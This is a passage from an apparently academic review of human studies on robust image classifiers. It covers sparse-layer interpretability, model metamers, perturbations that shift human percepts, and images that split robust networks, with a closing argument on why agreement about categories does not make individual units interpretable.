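People and robust networks agree in some tests and clearly disagree in others. Most of these tests ask people to name the object in an image, without showing them what any unit responds to. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) came closer to the forced-choice task in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* by showing people visualizations of several units and asking them to predict the classifier's behaviour.

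### Predicting a classifier from a few of its units

The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes a score for each class $c$ by adding up the activations of the 2,048 units before it, each multiplied by a weight:

$$s_c(x)=b_c+\sum_{i=1}^{2048}w_{ci}\,a_i(x)$$

With 1,000 classes, this layer has about two million weights, too many for anyone to read. Wong and colleagues kept the trained units but fitted a new last layer, adding a penalty on the weights $w$ to the usual loss:

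$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1\right]$$

The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The main human study used a robust ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3. The new sparse layer used an average of about 39 units per class and classified 57.65% of test images correctly, compared with about 61% for the original dense layer.

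In each trial, people saw visualizations of five units that the layer uses for one class, along with each unit's weight. Without being told the class, they chose which of three photographs best matched the visualizations. For the class "quill", for example, the visualizations might show a feathery texture and a glass bottle. The correct photograph was the one the network gave the highest probability of being a quill. It came from the top 0.01% of test images for that class, and the other two from the 98th to 99th and the 90th to 95th percentiles.

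In about 1,000 trials per layer, people chose correctly 63.0 ± 3.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 ± 3.1% with the dense layer. Guessing would give 33.3%. With the sparse layer, people still chose correctly 57.3% of the time when the correct photograph belonged to a different class, so they were predicting the network's response and not just recognizing typical members of the class.

Both layers use the same robust units, and adversarial training had already made their visualizations readable, but that was not enough with the dense layer. Five units are only a small part of a dense layer's sum, so people could have understood all five and still had little idea of the total.

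This may be a bigger problem for robust networks than for standard ones. Wong and colleagues also measured how accurate each network remained when it could use only the ten units with the largest weights for each class:

| ResNet-50 and last layer | Accuracy with all units | Accuracy with ten units per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, dense | 74.03% | 58.46% |
| Standard, sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% |
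| Robust, dense | 61.23% | 28.99% |
| Robust, sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% |

With the dense layer, ten units preserve 79% of the standard network's accuracy but only 47% of the robust network's. The robust network seems to spread its evidence for a class over more units, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that its late layers contain more colour units and fewer object units. A standard network's visualizations would probably be harder to read, but a few of them would explain more of the network's decision. Wong and colleagues did not run the human study on a standard network, so it is unknown which effect would matter more.

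A second study used the robust network to examine misclassified photographs. For each one, the researchers found the unit that most favoured the wrong class over the right one. For 5,673 photographs, about 26% of the errors, setting this unit to zero corrected the answer. The researchers showed people 1,330 of these photographs without labels, each with two visualizations. One showed the unit that most favoured the correct class, and the other showed either the unit behind the mistake or a random unit.

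People said that the unit behind the mistake matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random unit. The 70.7% is less informative on its own, because people had to select at least one of the two visualizations. The task is close to predicting a unit's activation, since the unit behind a mistake must have been active in the photograph and a random unit usually would not be. The photographs also didn't have to be among the unit's most activating images. The study supports the idea that visualizations of robust units are informative, but it didn't include a standard network for comparison.

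A third study used a standard ResNet-50. People looked at six photographs from two classes, all of which strongly activated the same unit, and said whether they saw a common pattern. They saw a pattern in 20% more cases when the unit came from a sparse layer. These studies used robust and standard networks in different tasks, so they don't show whether adversarial training helps people predict a classifier's behavior.

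### Recognizing what a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did compare standard and robust networks. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at some stage of a network. If $A$ contains all the activations at that stage for the photograph and $A'$ those for the new image, the researchers start from noise and use gradient descent on the pixels to reduce

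$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

They ran 24,000 steps for each image. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of images match each other, and if the network gave the image and the photograph the same label. The network therefore labels the metamer of an elephant photograph as an elephant. The question is whether people also see an elephant.

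The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 icons. People recognized roughly 89% of the unaltered photographs, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing.

People recognized metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. For standard networks, recognition fell stage by stage and was close to chance at the end, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison were significantly more recognizable. Training type accounted for more than 85% of the variance left after removing other effects (partial $\eta^2>0.85$). People still recognized late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

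Two controls make this result more convincing. Training on random changes of the same size did not produce the same benefit, so it matters that the changes are adversarial. The researchers also added a smoothness penalty, much like the regularization in feature visualization, while making metamers for a standard AlexNet. The penalty made the metamers more recognizable, but still less so than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

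More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognizability had a rank correlation of 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant. Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust without adversarial training, yet one had much more recognizable metamers. Adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognizable by doing something besides making a network harder to attack.

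A stronger preference for shape probably does not explain this. Networks trained on stylized photographs also rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that these networks' metamers were no more recognizable than those of standard networks.

A better clue is that when people could not recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. So a standard network seems to be insensitive to some differences between images that affect recognition by people and other networks. Other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that the training removes some of these peculiarities.

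Participants in this experiment learned nothing about individual units, but metamers can make a unit's activation hard to predict. Suppose a late unit responds to feathers and has an activation of 8 for a photograph of an eagle. Its activation for the eagle's metamer is also about 8. If the metamer looks like noise, someone who believes the unit responds to feathers will wrongly predict a low activation. A sensible description of a unit therefore fails on many images for standard networks, and probably on fewer for robust networks. These images are synthetic, though, so the description could still work for ordinary photographs.

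### Changing what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether an attack on a robust network also changes what people see. Tsipras and colleagues had already judged such images by eye. In their experiment, Gaziv and colleagues showed 119 online participants each image for 200 milliseconds and had them choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

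The researchers altered photographs using four ResNet-50s, one standard and three trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some changes only had to stop the network from choosing the correct category, while others had to make it choose a particular new one. The largest changes in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30, ten times the middle training budget. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each pixel value by about 8% of its range. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the researchers estimate that random changes of up to 30 do not affect what people recognize.

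Changes of size 30 made using the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to report something other than the original category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size made using the standard network had almost no effect. When changes made using the robust network were designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the new category, within the same limit, did not work.

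The result did not depend much on the starting image. When the network started from pictures from the internet and social media, 55% of people reported the intended category, compared with 70% when it started from noise. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds also made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to be a mistake people make only at a quick glance.

People still needed changes about twice as large to be affected as often as a second robust network with the same type of training. Changes made using a network trained with a budget of 3 worked best on people. A budget of 10 was slightly less effective, and a budget of 1 was much less effective. This again suggests that an intermediate budget works best, but Gaziv and colleagues tested only three robust networks.

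The method is closely related to feature visualization, but it targets a class score instead of a unit's activation, and participants name what they see instead of predicting a unit's response. The experiment is good evidence that changing an image using a robust network's gradients adds things people recognize. This could explain why synthetic images were more useful for robust units in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. However, the experiment does not test whether a particular unit responds to those things.

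### Images that split robust networks

The experiments above looked for changes that affect both robust networks and people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for disagreement instead. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image, they gave two of these networks different target classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.

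A version of the image generator BigGAN produced the images from 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two classes. A search program varied these inputs and kept the ones that worked best, without using gradients. If $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability the first network gives to its target class $A$, and $f_2(B\mid x)$ the second network's probability for $B$, the program tried to minimize

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

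This measure is close to zero only when both networks are confident and give different answers. The researchers used eight classes and all six pairs of networks. For each combination, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement. Ten of the 60 participants judged each of the resulting 1,008 images, choosing between the two target classes and saying how sure they were, with no time limit.

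On images designed to make two networks disagree, a network's answer matched an individual participant's answer 51.3% of the time for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority answer of the other nine participants matched that person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous for people to judge. Even when all ten participants agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

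The figures near 50% are not as bad for the networks as they sound, because the two networks being compared give opposite answers on every image. Each participant must agree with exactly one of them, so their scores add up to 100%. The average across all four networks therefore has to be 50%, however well they match people on other images, and the four reported scores do average exactly 50%.

The construction did not force every network to score near 50%, though. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who categorized images as one of the four networks does, with a realistic amount of inconsistency, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. So the experiment could have revealed one network much closer to people than the others, but it didn't. The experiment also shows that a search can find images on which each network confidently disagrees with people, but it doesn't show how common those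 images are.

Networks that the search had not targeted matched people more often. The four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made so that two of the others would disagree. The researchers then tested 17 further robust networks on all 1,008 images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This comparison is fairer than the one with a majority of nine, because averaging several people's answers removes some of their mistakes.

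The 17 networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as with people. If they all shared the same non-human way of categorizing these images, they should have agreed with one another more often. As with metamers, much of the disagreement seems to be specific to each network.

The researchers selected the images because robust networks disagreed about them, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs. This selection also makes the images unusually difficult for other robust networks. Some images contain forms that are hard to describe, and participants had to choose one of two labels even if neither fitted well.

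The study included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training increases or reduces agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who made similar images for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. When a standard and a robust network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

### How can both results hold?

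If a series of images changes gradually from a lion ($t=0$) into a race car ($t=1$), people might start to label the image a race car at $t=0.5$, one robust network at 0.4 and another at 0.6. All three respond to the same visible change, so moving an image far enough along the series changes all three labels. Gaziv and colleagues found this kind of agreement.

Between 0.4 and 0.6, however, the two networks disagree. If a search selects images evenly from this range, people agree with the first network on half of them and with the second on the other half, although each network agrees with people on 90% of the whole series. A standard network could have its boundary in the right place on this series and still change its answer because of a faint pattern that leaves $t$ the same and that people would not notice.

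Real images vary in many more ways than this, but the example shows that networks can share visual structure with people and still place their category boundaries differently. Adversarial training can allow this because it doesn't directly teach networks how to classify images far from the training photographs, such as those BigGAN produced. Reznik and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They found no significant relationship between the 17 networks' robustness and their agreement with people, which is similar to Feather and colleagues' result among adversarially trained networks.

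The type of robustness may also explain part of the difference. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with an L2 limit, and found that networks with the per-pixel limit were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category. Networks trained with an L2 limit might therefore do better on images designed to make them disagree, but nobody has tested this.

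### Why agreement about images doesn't explain a unit

A network can agree with people about categories even if its units are impossible to understand. Let $a$ be the activations in the layer before the last, and $W$ the weights that turn them into class scores. Now rotate the activations with a matrix $Q$ and undo the rotation in the weights:

$$Wa=(WQ^{\top})(Qa),\qquad \lVert Qa-Qa'\rVert=\lVert a-a'\rVert$$

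The first equation says that the class scores stay exactly the same, so the experiments with altered photographs and with images that split networks would have the same results. The second says that two images with matching activations still match, so the metamers stay the same too. But the units have changed. If one original unit responds to feathers ($a_1$) and another to wheels ($a_2$), a rotation by 45 degrees produces a unit with activation

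$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

After the rotation, the mixed unit responds equally to a feather with activation 4 and a wheel with activation 4, giving about 2.8 for each. A person who has learned about only one of the two will often predict the unit's response wrongly, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed. So none of these three tests can establish that a network's units are easy to understand. Wong and colleagues' tasks differ because they show people individual units, which the rotation would mix.

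People can also predict what a unit responds to when they disagree with the network's labels. For example, they could perfectly predict a unit that responds to red, even if the network labels a red lion a race car.

Trained networks that agree with people may still tend to have understandable units, as did the one transformer that became easier to interpret after further training on human judgments. Researchers could use metamers to check this for robust networks. They could show people the usual reference photographs for a unit, but replace the two query photographs with their metamers from the unit's own layer. The correct answer would stay the same because the metamers produce nearly the same activations as the photographs. If people did almost as well with metamers as with photographs for the robust ResNet-50, but fell to chance for the standard one, what they had learned about the robust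 units would apply to a wider range of images.
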